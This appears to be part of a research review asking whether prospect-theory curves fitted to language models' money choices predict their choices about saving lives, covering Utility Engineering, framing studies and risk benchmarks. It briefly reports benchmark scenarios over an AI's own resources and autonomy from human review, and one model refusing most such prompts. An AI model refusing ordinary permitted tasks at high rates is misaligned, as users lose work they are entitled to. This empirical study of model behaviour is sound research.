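The next table compares the fitted curves for losses, where the studies differ most from the usual results for money.

| Study | What the chooser could lose | Effect of each further loss | Weight of a chance of loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | own money | smaller | too high for small chances, too low for large ones | 2.25 |
| Kemel and Paraschiv | strangers' lives | not among the main differences from money | lower than for public money | higher than for public money |
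| Taheri and Wang | lives in a rescue | larger for most people | too low for small and large chances | no estimate |
| Attema and colleagues | years of own life | larger | about right for an even chance | 1.18 |

For gains, the curves fitted to choices about money also describe choices about lives reasonably well, and the students' answers about gaining years were close to the 1992 predictions. Kemel and Paraschiv found that people treated lives and public money differently when losses were involved. There is the least evidence about small chances of saving many strangers.

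People's curves for losses of life differ from their curves for losses of money. Both studies of strangers' lives found lower probability weights than research on money would suggest, although each study used a different standard of comparison. The value function for deaths or lost years may also curve in the opposite direction from the one for money. Loss aversion (λ) was higher for strangers' lives and apparently lower for years of one's own life, so no single correction would convert a λ for money into one for lives.

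The best benchmark for a model's choices about lives is therefore a group of people who answer the same questions in the same wording. Without such a group, researchers can use the 1992 curves as a rough comparison for lives saved, but not for deaths. A model that treats the 20th death as worse than the first would differ from the 1992 estimates but agree with most participants in the rescue experiments.

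## What have language models' choices about numbers of lives shown?

Nobody can yet compare a model with people in this way, because no published study appears to have fitted both a value function and a weighting function to a language model's choices about lives. The fits by Marks and Vollberg and the other studies described so far concern money. For lives, there seem to be no estimates of α, γ or λ from gambles, and no certainty equivalents to calculate them from. Researchers have mostly studied how models choose between numbers of lives when each option's outcome is certain.

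In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came closest to fitting both a value function and a probability-weighting function. They estimated the utility a model assigns to outcomes such as "600 people who identify as Christian are saved from terminal illness", and fitted a curve relating utility to the number of people. In a separate experiment, they tested whether models value lotteries at their expected utility, which bears on probability weighting.

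### From noisy choices to utilities

They prompt the model with two observations about the state of the world, ask which implied state it would prefer, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They present each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, at temperature 1.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. They assumed that the utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with its own mean m and standard deviation d. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

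P(1 over 2) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(d₁² + d₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model picks the first outcome 76 percent of the time. The fit looks for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed shares.

The main set had 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, mostly pairs with similar estimated utilities. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92 percent of pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50 percent for a simulated chooser answering at random. So GPT-4o ranks these outcomes fairly consistently. But this score measures only how often the fit predicts which outcome the model prefers, so it is weak evidence about the distances between utilities, which determine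 the shape of a value function.

### A logarithmic curve for lives

To compare the lives of different groups, Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for various numbers of people from each group, and then fitted a logarithmic curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln N + b_X.

On this curve, going from 1 to 10 people saved adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. They report that the curve often fits very well, but they left out any group with a mean squared error above 0.05. The example they plot shows amounts of well-being for particular individuals rather than numbers of lives.

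The exchange rate between two groups follows from setting their utilities equal. Saving N people from group X is as good as saving

exp((a_X · ln N + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y)

people from group Y. If both curves have the same slope a, each life in group X is worth exp((b_X − b_Y)/a) lives in group Y, whatever N is. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist.

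These ratios depend on how strongly the model responds to numbers as well as on how much it favours a group. If the gap between two groups is 0.5 units of utility, the exchange rate is 2.7 lives to one with a slope of 0.5 and 12 to one with a slope of 0.2. A model that responds weakly to numbers can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even if its preference between the groups is slight.

If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the number of people. For example, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 and intercepts of 0 and −0.8, one life in the first group is worth about 7 in the second, but 100 lives are worth about 2,340, or about 23 each.

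### Why the curve may not predict gambles

GPT-4o's choices involved no gambles, so reading the logarithmic curve as a value function doesn't justify concluding that the model would be extremely cautious in gambles with lives. As Mazeika and colleagues note, consistent preferences between sure outcomes determine a utility function only up to monotonic transformations, so any stretching of the function that preserves the order of outcomes fits equally well. If a model always chose to save more people rather than fewer, a straight line would fit its choices as well as a logarithm.

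The curvature must therefore come from the noise in the choices, which can have more than one cause. Two imaginary choosers illustrate this. The first assigns saving N people a utility of ln N, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for every N. The second values every life equally, but its estimate of each number has a standard deviation of 30 percent of that number, much as a person can easily tell 10 dots from 20 but struggles to tell 110 from 120. The table shows how often each chooser picks the larger number.

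| Numbers saved | Logarithmic value, constant noise | Equal value per life, proportional noise |
|---|---|---|
| 600 or 500 | 67% | 67% |
| 600 or 400 | 83% | 82% |
| 600 or 300 | 95% | 93% |
| 600 or 200 | over 99% | 98% |

With 20 answers per pair, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for the first pair and 5 for the third, so the two choosers would be very hard to tell apart, even though they would value gambles differently. For example, a programme might have a one-third chance of saving 600 people and otherwise save 100. If both choosers weight outcomes by their stated probabilities, the first would value the programme as much as saving 182 people for certain, and the second as much as saving 267.

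All-or-nothing gambles cause a further problem for logarithmic utility, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A chooser who maximises expected logarithmic utility would rather save one person for certain than accept a 99.9 percent chance of saving 600. Power functions with a small α behave similarly, because the logarithm is the limit of the power function, suitably rescaled, as α approaches 0. With α = 0.1 and undistorted probabilities, a one-third chance of saving 600 people is worth only about as much as saving a hundredth of a life for certain.

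A curve such as ln(1 + N/k) avoids the infinity, because it is zero when N is zero and close to a logarithm when N is much larger than k. But the value of a gamble that might save nobody then depends heavily on k. A one-third chance of saving 600 people is worth about as much as saving 7 people for certain if k is 1, and fewer than 2 if k is 0.1. The two curves have almost the same shape above ten survivors, so an experimenter can hardly tell which is right from choices between large numbers of survivors. To find k, the experimenter has to measure how much worse the model considers saving nobody than saving a few people.

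### The lottery test

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they estimated for models extend to gambles. They treated each lottery, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", as another outcome and estimated its utility from the model's choices. They compared this estimate with the lottery's expected utility, calculated from the utilities of its possible outcomes. The average gap between the two was smaller for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the gap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

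They found a similar but weaker trend (correlation −0.68) for uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chances.

If a lottery's utility matched its expected utility exactly, this would be good evidence that the utilities from sure choices also apply to gambles and that the model doesn't distort probabilities. With a logarithmic curve for lives, it would also imply great caution. The model would value an even chance of saving either 100 people or only one the same as saving ten for certain, so it would rather save 11 for certain than take the gamble. But the researchers report only one average error per model, not separate errors for lotteries over lives.

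The errors are also too large to rule out probability weighting like people's. They range from roughly 0.3 for the best models to 1.0 for the weakest, on a scale where utilities lie between about −3 and 3. If the two outcomes of a lottery are one unit of utility apart, the 1992 weighting function for gains would lower the utility of an even chance of the better outcome by only 0.08, and that of a 90 percent chance by 0.19. Both shifts are smaller than the average error of even the best models.

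Looking at the direction of the errors would be more informative. If a lottery L gives a better outcome x with probability p and otherwise a worse outcome y, its utility implies the weight

w(p) = (U(L) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

Plotting these weights against the stated probabilities would show the weighting function, provided the utilities of the sure outcomes have the right curvature. An average of absolute errors does not show the function's shape, because it treats overvalued and undervalued lotteries alike.

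### Did the models think they were choosing?

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic on an online forum reran parts of the study with its published code. The critic asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to choose between saving a terminally ill person from death and receiving $30. When saving the person was option A, the model had a 68 percent probability of choosing the money. Asked to explain, the model wrote that the money would be a tangible benefit to it, and it showed no sign of recognising that the person would die if it took the $30.

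The critic concluded that the model was comparing the options as news rather than choosing which event would happen. People recover from serious illnesses every day, so one more recovery is hardly news, whereas an unexpected gift of $30 is. When the critic rewrote both options to state that the person would die if the model took the money, the model chose the life more than 99.9 percent of the time, whichever option came first.

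The critic then gave GPT-4o a similarly rewritten prompt about groups of people. Each option now stated how many people from one group would survive and how many from the other would die.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Mazeika and colleagues | Rerun with original wording | Rerun with deaths stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | about 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | about 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

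The paper's first author replied that he couldn't reproduce the choice of $30. In his trial, GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 95 percent of the time. Option order and sampling may explain part of this disagreement, since the critic found that the model almost always chose the life when the order was reversed, and that repeated calls with the same prompt gave different probabilities. The first author added that the experiment on terminal illness used sums of money only as a reference scale, and that nearly all the sums ranked below saving lives.

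The two sides disagreed less on the main point than it seemed. The first author said the prompts were meant to compare the states of the world implied by two pieces of news, and agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. He also reported that exchange rates came much closer to one when the model reasoned before answering, and accepted that a model doesn't have a single utility function.

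The critic answered that, on this reading, the paper had not measured the value of a life. News that an American has been saved from malaria also implies that an American had malaria, which could be a sign of an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the same news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more. This is a strong objection to calling the exchange rates a moral bias, but the preference that remained with the rewritten prompts still needs an explanation.

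The rerun with the original wording supports the direction of the published results, but the rewritten prompts show that their size depends heavily on the wording. A fall from 6.2 to 1.7 means that the gap between the groups, divided by the slope, fell from 1.82 to 0.53. The rewritten prompts don't show whether this happened because GPT-4o's choices favoured one group less or because they depended more on the numbers of lives. A slope 3.4 times as steep would account for the whole change, even with the same gap.

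In the later conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model is free to assume its own baseline. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for instance, may assign little utility to news of a cure. They report finding little distortion from this. They had also found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated the prompts, relabelled the options or rephrased the question. None of these changes specified what would happen to the people the model didn't choose, which was the detail that mattered in the critic's experiment.

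### When pictures make the numbers matter less

How much the numbers of lives affect a model's choices can also depend on how a dilemma is presented. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept both text and images. In nine dilemmas, an action would save some people and sacrifice others, and the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed ranged from 1:10 to 10:1.

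Each model received the dilemmas in three forms. The first was a short text. In the second, the model described an image of the scene and copied out the text written into it, then decided from its own description. The third was the image itself, with the same text written into it. Comparing the second form with the third separates the effect of seeing the image from the effect of having more detail.

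With text, most models acted more often as the ratio improved. LLaMA-3.2-90B, for example, acted in about 10 percent of cases at 1:10 and 60 percent at 10:1. Descriptions gave results similar to text. With images, the same model acted in 30 to 35 percent of cases, whatever the ratio. The models could read the text in the images almost perfectly, so misread numbers are unlikely to explain the difference.

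The effect was not universal. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed more consistent than most of the others, and Qwen3-VL-32B stayed more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini's results call for some caution because it often refused to answer dilemmas in text but almost never refused with images.

A flatter response looks like a more strongly curved value function, but it could equally reflect lower choice sensitivity. If an action saves x people and kills y, one can write the log-odds of acting as

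t + μ · [x^α − λ · y^α],

where t is a general tendency to act. Between the two extreme ratios, LLaMA's log-odds rose by 2.6 with text and by only 0.23 with images. Suppose that the ratios stand for one and ten people, and that α is 1 with text. A fall in μ to about an eleventh of its earlier value would explain the change, and so would a fall in α to about 0.25, with t adjusting in both cases.

The two explanations imply very different values for gambles. If only μ fell, a one-third chance of saving 600 people would still be worth as much as saving 200 for certain, provided the model doesn't distort probabilities. If α fell to 0.25, the same chance would be worth only as much as saving about 7. Yang and colleagues' dilemmas contain no stated probabilities, so they can't show which explanation is right. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, so the percentages show how often a model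 acted across different scenarios, not how firmly it preferred an option within one.

LLaVA-v1.6-34B illustrates a third possibility. It acted in about 10 percent of cases with text and nearly always with images, whatever the ratio. This is mainly a change in t, and it provides little evidence about how the model values additional lives.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the numbers together with the race, gender and profession of the people in a trolley problem, where diverting a vehicle kills some people to save others. They used a statistical model to estimate each factor's influence on the decisions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, numbers accounted for about 22 percent of the influence with descriptions and less than 5 percent with images, while the share due to personal characteristics rose from 58 to 95 percent.

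The share for personal characteristics can grow because the numbers have less influence, without the model's preferences between groups becoming stronger. In another part of the study, where the numbers on both sides were equal, most of these preferences almost disappeared with images.

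## Do curves fitted to money predict a model's choices about lives?

Without fitted curves for lives, the obvious substitute is a pair of curves fitted to money. If the money curves also described choices about lives, an experimenter could estimate α and γ from dollar gambles and calculate what the model would recommend in a rescue. No published study seems to have tested this with numbers of lives, but several experiments have changed what is at stake in a gamble, or the story around it, and recorded whether the choices changed.

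### Shared parameters, a shared form or no curve

The claim that curves fitted to money predict a model's choices about lives has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the same α and γ describe both sets of choices, and only μ may differ, because it depends on the unit. In the weak version, a power function and a weighting function still describe the choices about lives, but with their own α and γ. If both versions are false, no such curve describes the choices about lives, perhaps because the model follows a rule or because its choices depend on the story.

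If choices about money and lives share the same parameters, an experimenter can predict choices about lives from dollar gambles alone. If they share only the form of the curves, the experimenter has to ask some questions about lives before predicting the answers to others. If no curve fits, the only reliable way to predict a model's advice is to test it on cases close to those in which people will use it. For people, the curves used for money describe choices about gains in lives tolerably well and choices about losses poorly, so the most one could claim is probably that the form is shared.

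### The same numbers in different stories

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, offered five models the same three options in several stories. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The options were a certain 0.5 points, a 50 percent chance of 1 point and a 25 percent chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value. The points stood for market share, career advancement, a lead in a championship match, territory or control of a trade route. Each story had a version about seizing an opportunity and a version about averting a loss, and each model answered each version 25 times. The table gives the percentages for all five models together.

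| Story | Safest option, gain version | Safest option, loss version | Riskiest option, gain version | Riskiest option, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Career change | 42 | 87 | 5 | 0 |
| Championship match | 89 | 8 | 1 | 86 |
| Maritime crisis | 55 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Border dispute | 68 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade route | 82 | 88 | 0 | 0 |

In the loss versions, the models mostly took the riskiest option in the championship match and the safest one in the career change. A different μ can't explain this, because μ doesn't affect which option a model prefers. The loss wording also led every model to take more risk in the match, as prospect theory predicts, but less in the career change.

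Payne's summary describes the framing effects as far larger in military stories than in civilian ones, but the championship match produced the largest effect by a wide margin. That story may also exaggerate the effect. In the gain version, the match is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead could be enough to win. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points, and no option closes the gap. A coach who cares only about the title has good reason to play safe in the first case and take risks in the second, even if the value of points has no curvature. The military options have a similar problem, because escalation could cause deaths that the points leave out. Fitting v(x) to the points would attribute all these influences to α.

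The options in this design have equal expected value, so even a slight preference can decide the choice. The results show that the story can change which option a model chooses in such cases, but not how many points a model would give up for certainty. The models with extended reasoning did not differ consistently from the others. The o3 model calculated expected values in most of its answers about military crises, but this could not settle the choice because the values were equal.

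Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in bare mathematical notation. The prompt specified a linear value function, V(Δ) = Δ, and asked for the action with the highest expected value. When the models could declare indifference, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196, whether the problem started at the reference point or below it. Payne concludes that the framing effects come from language. But indifference was the correct answer under the value function in the prompt, so these results are not evidence about the models' own curves. When Payne required a single choice, both models picked the certain option every time. This suggests that they break ties in favour of certainty, as most of the models in Marks and Vollberg's study did.

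### From dollars to grain, autonomy and years of life

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, by researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities, covers more goods and newer models, and measures certainty equivalents. Every gamble has even chances. In one set, nine models chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none. Depending on the version, the tokens were worthless or determined how much computing hardware an AI would get, how strongly its later answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person would receive.

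Another set has 13 realistic scenarios. Seven concern an AI system's own resources or standing, such as its energy supply or the share of decisions it may make without human review. The other six concern pension returns, grain harvests, a subway extension, school test scores, biodiversity and a medical treatment. None has outcomes measured in lives saved. The medical scenario comes closest, with a drug that gives half of all patients 15 more years of life and the other half two more years. But each patient faces that risk separately, rather than the whole group facing it at once as in a rescue gamble.

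To separate the effect of what was at stake from the effect of the numbers, the researchers measured each model's certainty equivalents for 16 bare dollar gambles. They placed each answer on a scale from 0, the gamble's worse outcome, to 1, its better outcome, so that 0.5 is the expected value. From these answers they predicted where the model's answer would fall on the scale for any gamble of a given size and spread, and compared the predictions with its answers in the other 21 cases. They didn't fit a value function, partly because earlier studies had found no stable one for language models.

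The table shows how the models valued the token gamble when no consequence was attached, and how their other answers compared with the dollar predictions. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that chose 10 certain tokens over the gamble, but chose the gamble over 9, has a certainty equivalent of 9.5.

| Model | Even chance of 20 tokens, for itself | Even chance of 20 tokens, for a person | Other answers compared with dollar predictions |
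|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | more cautious about pensions only |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | more cautious about pensions only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | more cautious about pensions only |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | no clear difference |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | more cautious in 9 of the 13 scenarios |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | varied by scenario |
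| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | less cautious in token and AI scenarios |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | less cautious in all 21 cases |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | no usable dollar predictions |

For the first four models, choices between dollar gambles with no story attached predicted answers about grain, biodiversity and years of life. For three of them, the predictions failed only in the pension scenario, which is also about money. Their explanations mentioned pension funds' obligations and the hardship a shortfall would cause retired teachers. The story around a gamble can evidently affect a model's choices more than whether the gamble is over money.

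Claude Opus 5 is the main counterexample. Its largest shift was in the scenario about making decisions without human review, where its position on the scale was 0.44 below the prediction. In its explanations, it usually calculated that the gamble had the higher expected value, then gave other reasons for declining it, such as the value of human oversight. A scenario about lives would also offer many such reasons.

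The middle columns show that five models were more cautious when a person would receive the tokens than when the model itself would. This also complicates any comparison between money and lives, so gambles over lives should be compared with gambles over public money, as in the human experiment by Kemel and Paraschiv.

Whether the curves predict a model's choices also depends on how much error is allowed. Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell by more than one token when a person was the beneficiary, but the researchers count both answers as consistent with its dollar choices because each was within 0.04 of the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. For a gamble that saves either 600 people or nobody, an error of 0.04 corresponds to 24 lives.

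### A test with matched gambles

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) gives models nearly matched choices about money and lives. Its scenarios put 600 people, 600 pieces of municipal equipment, $600,000 or 600 hectares of land at risk, and the safe option always saves a third of the total. For people and equipment, the gamble has a one-third chance of saving everything. For money, the scenario gives the chance only as between 10 and 50 percent, so a model that chooses differently about money than about lives may be reacting to the vague odds. The headline results also pool all four topics.

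A test that could decide between the three possibilities would use the same outcomes, probabilities and wording in both domains, with the model advising a public body each time. Some gambles should save someone even if they fail, since all-or-nothing gambles can't separate α from the height of the weighting function. The experimenter would then

1. fit α, γ and μ to the choices about money;
2. divide the gambles about lives into two halves;
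3. keep α and γ from the money fit and refit only μ to one half;
4. fit α, γ and μ afresh to that same half;
5. use both fits to predict the choices in the other half.

If the money parameters predict the held-out half of the choices about lives about as well as a separate fit to the other half does, the two domains share their parameters. If the separate fit predicts clearly better, and scores close to the best possible given the model's inconsistency, the domains share only the form of the curves. If both predict badly, neither claim holds. The two halves must contain different gambles, not just different runs of the same ones.

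Suppose a model has α = γ = 1 for money, and the separate fit for lives gives α = 0.68 and γ = 1. A held-out prompt offers an even chance of saving 400 people against 170 for certain. The money parameters value the gamble at 200 lives and the separate fit values it at 145, so they predict opposite preferences. Say the money parameters with the refitted μ predict that the model will gamble in 60 percent of runs, and the separate fit predicts 25 percent. If the model gambles in 20 of 100 runs, the log-likelihood is −83.5 for the money parameters and −50.7 for the separate fit. Predicting 50 percent would give −69.3, so the transferred curves do worse than chance on this prompt. If they predict the wrong preference for most of the gambles, refitting can only push μ towards zero, which moves every prediction towards 50 percent, so a collapse in μ is a sign that transfer has failed.

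The experiment also needs a control that tests whether parameters fitted to one set of money prompts predict choices in a reworded set. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from their token scores in a portfolio task. All were risk-averse to some degree, but the estimates changed with the prompt. If parameters can't predict choices in reworded money prompts, their failure to predict choices about lives is only weak evidence that a model treats lives differently from money. The curves may not even fit the original choices about money, as with the Gemma model that Zhu and colleagues tested.

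### What a switch at 120 would mean

The model with α = γ = 1 for money should value a one-third chance of saving 600 people the same as saving 200 for certain. If it instead gambles when the sure option saves fewer than 120 people and takes the sure option when it saves more, the prediction from the money curves is wrong. Uncertainty about α can't explain the gap, since even if α were known only to lie between 0.96 and 1.04, the predicted switch would be between 191 and 209 people.

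But the answer doesn't show which curve is different for lives. If the model takes probabilities at face value, then

α = ln(1/3) / ln(120/600) = 0.68.

If the model counts every life equally, the one-third chance has a weight of 120/600, or 0.2. In the Tversky-Kahneman form, both γ = 0.36 and γ = 1.69 give this weight. The model could instead calculate expected lives saved and add a fixed bonus of 80 lives to any certain rescue. The table shows what each explanation predicts for other gambles.

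| Explanation | One-third chance of 600 | 0.1 chance of 600 | 0.9 chance of 600 | One-third chance of 600, otherwise 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money curves, α = γ = 1 | 200 | 60 | 540 | 267 |
| α = 0.68, γ = 1 | 120 | 21 | 514 | 236 |
| α = 1, w(p) = p^1.46 | 120 | 21 | 514 | 200 |
| α = 1, γ = 1.69 | 120 | 13 | 550 | 200 |
| α = 1, γ = 0.36 | 120 | 102 | 222 | 200 |
| Bonus of 80 lives for certainty | 120 | none | 460 | 187 |

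A question about a 90 percent chance would be enough to reveal γ = 0.36. Under the bonus rule, the model would refuse a one-in-ten chance of saving 600 people no matter how few people the certain option saved. The second and third rows differ only in the last column, where the gamble saves someone in either case.

### Six lives, 600 and six million

The test should also vary the number of people at stake, because a power function predicts the same ratio of certainty equivalent to stake at every scale. If a model values a one-third chance of saving 600 people the same as saving 120 for certain, it should value the same chance of saving six million as much as saving 1.2 million for certain, and the same chance of saving six as much as saving 1.2.

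The sure option can't save 1.2 people, so the experimenter has to measure the last case differently. One way is to keep the sure option at two rescues and raise the chance of saving all six until the model switches to the gamble. With α = 0.68 and undistorted probabilities, it switches at 47 percent, compared with 33 percent if every life counts equally.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports that several models fail such a test for dollars. Each model chose between a sure amount and a gamble that was equally likely to pay 50 or 150 percent of its expected value, which rose from $10 to $10 million. A chooser with the 1992 human parameters would give up about 10 percent of the expected value for certainty at every stake. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing at $10 but about 8 percent at $10 million. The share rose from about 5 to 15 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10 to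 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 percent of expected value at every stake.

The four newer models have no single α for money that could be applied to lives. With undistorted probabilities, no positive α makes a chooser give up more than 13.4 percent of the expected value in these gambles, so α alone cannot explain Sonnet 5's caution at $10 million. The exponential function that Kemel and Paraschiv used would not solve the problem. If it produced a 15 percent sacrifice at $10 million, it would produce less than 2 percent at $1 million and practically none at $10.

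This also makes it unclear which dollar gambles have stakes comparable to a rescue. At $5 million a life, 600 lives would be worth $3 billion, far above the dollar stakes in the experiment. The experimenter should therefore fit the money curves at several scales and report which, if any, predicts the choices about lives.

If the ratio for lives changes between 600 and six million people, that rules out the power function, but the model might still care equally about each person. Six million deaths could also destroy a country's economy and health system, and the model might avoid the gamble because of those further harms. A change between six and 600 people would be easier to interpret.

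### Why the money curves might fail

Refusals can make choices about lives look different even when the underlying preferences are the same. Rethink Priorities excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its main analysis because the model refused so often, including 69 percent of the time when a person would receive tokens with no stated use. In the scenario about making decisions without human review, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did. With 100 runs in each order, about 90 percent of the remaining answers would come from the runs with the sure option first, so pooling the two orders would no longer cancel a preference for whichever option comes first. Refusals can also bias which models a study includes, as when Payne left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined the military scenarios.

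A model might also follow a rule against gambling with lives. Suppose it always prefers saving someone for certain to a gamble that might save nobody, but maximises expected lives saved when every outcome saves someone. It would choose to save one person for certain over a one-third chance of saving 600 and otherwise nobody. But it would treat a one-third chance of saving 600, and otherwise 100, as equal to saving 267 for certain. Fitted curves can closely match both answers with α = 0.1 and a weight of 0.53 for the one-third chance. But if the worse outcome saves 300 people instead of 100, the curves value the gamble at 435 lives, while the rule values it at 400.

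*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports some evidence that models can follow such rules consistently. When a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the models' answers were far from expected value but hardly changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. When the bad outcome was only a lower number, cautious answers were much less stable.

Models may also have memorized the disease problem and its usual answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, and others presented an ordinary task. Bose used both the textbook problem and new scenarios with the same structure, such as invented logistics failures. For each condition, Bose subtracted the share of sure choices in the loss version from the share in the gain version.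 This difference is about 0.50 for people.

The effect was close to zero when the prompt left out the experiment's name, but with the name it was 0.62 for the textbook problem and 0.79 for the invented scenarios. If the model had only memorised the answers to the original text, the effect should have been weaker in the new scenarios. Instead, the model seems to have learned what such an experiment usually finds and to have reproduced that result when the prompt named the experiment.

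Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all without extended reasoning. When given no additional information about the options, the models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often in loss versions than in gain versions. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the disease problem may be in the models' training data and that they couldn't check whether any model had seen their scenarios.

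Memory would distort a comparison of money and lives if it affected only the lives prompts. A model might calculate expected values for dollars but give the familiar answer when 600 people face a disease. The fit would then show a human-like α for lives that disappears in any other emergency. An experimenter can check for this by also testing similar numbers, such as a 32 percent chance of saving 570 people and a 35 percent chance of saving 640. The certainty equivalent as a share of the stake should change smoothly across these prompts. If only the one-third chance of saving 600 stands out, the model is probably recalling the problem.

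### When the curves transfer because of arithmetic

The test could also succeed simply because a model chooses by expected value for both dollars and lives. Reasoning models often choose this way, as in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, and a model that does so will have α = γ = 1 in both domains. Its money curves will then predict its choices about lives perfectly, but this wouldn't show that it would make the same trade-offs when a prompt gives no probabilities or when other consequences matter.

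Curves fitted to money seem increasingly likely to predict a model's choices about lives. Researchers at Rethink Priorities had two other language models classify the explanations that older and newer models gave for their choices. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. Older models usually calculated expected values correctly too, but they more often chose against the result because of the scenario.

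If curves fitted to money predict a model's choices about lives no better than expected value does, the match may only show that the model uses the same arithmetic for both. The curves can do better only if the model departs from expected value when money is at stake. Claude Opus 5's answers for a human beneficiary are a possible starting point, since it valued an even chance of 20 tokens at 7.98. If curvature explains all of this caution, α is about 0.75, and the model should value a one-third chance of saving 600 people at 140 lives. If weighting explains it, a γ of 0.57 fits the same answer and predicts 195 lives, close to the expected value of 200. The experimenter can't tell which explanation is right from even-chance gambles alone, and would have to repeat the money gambles at other probabilities before asking about lives.
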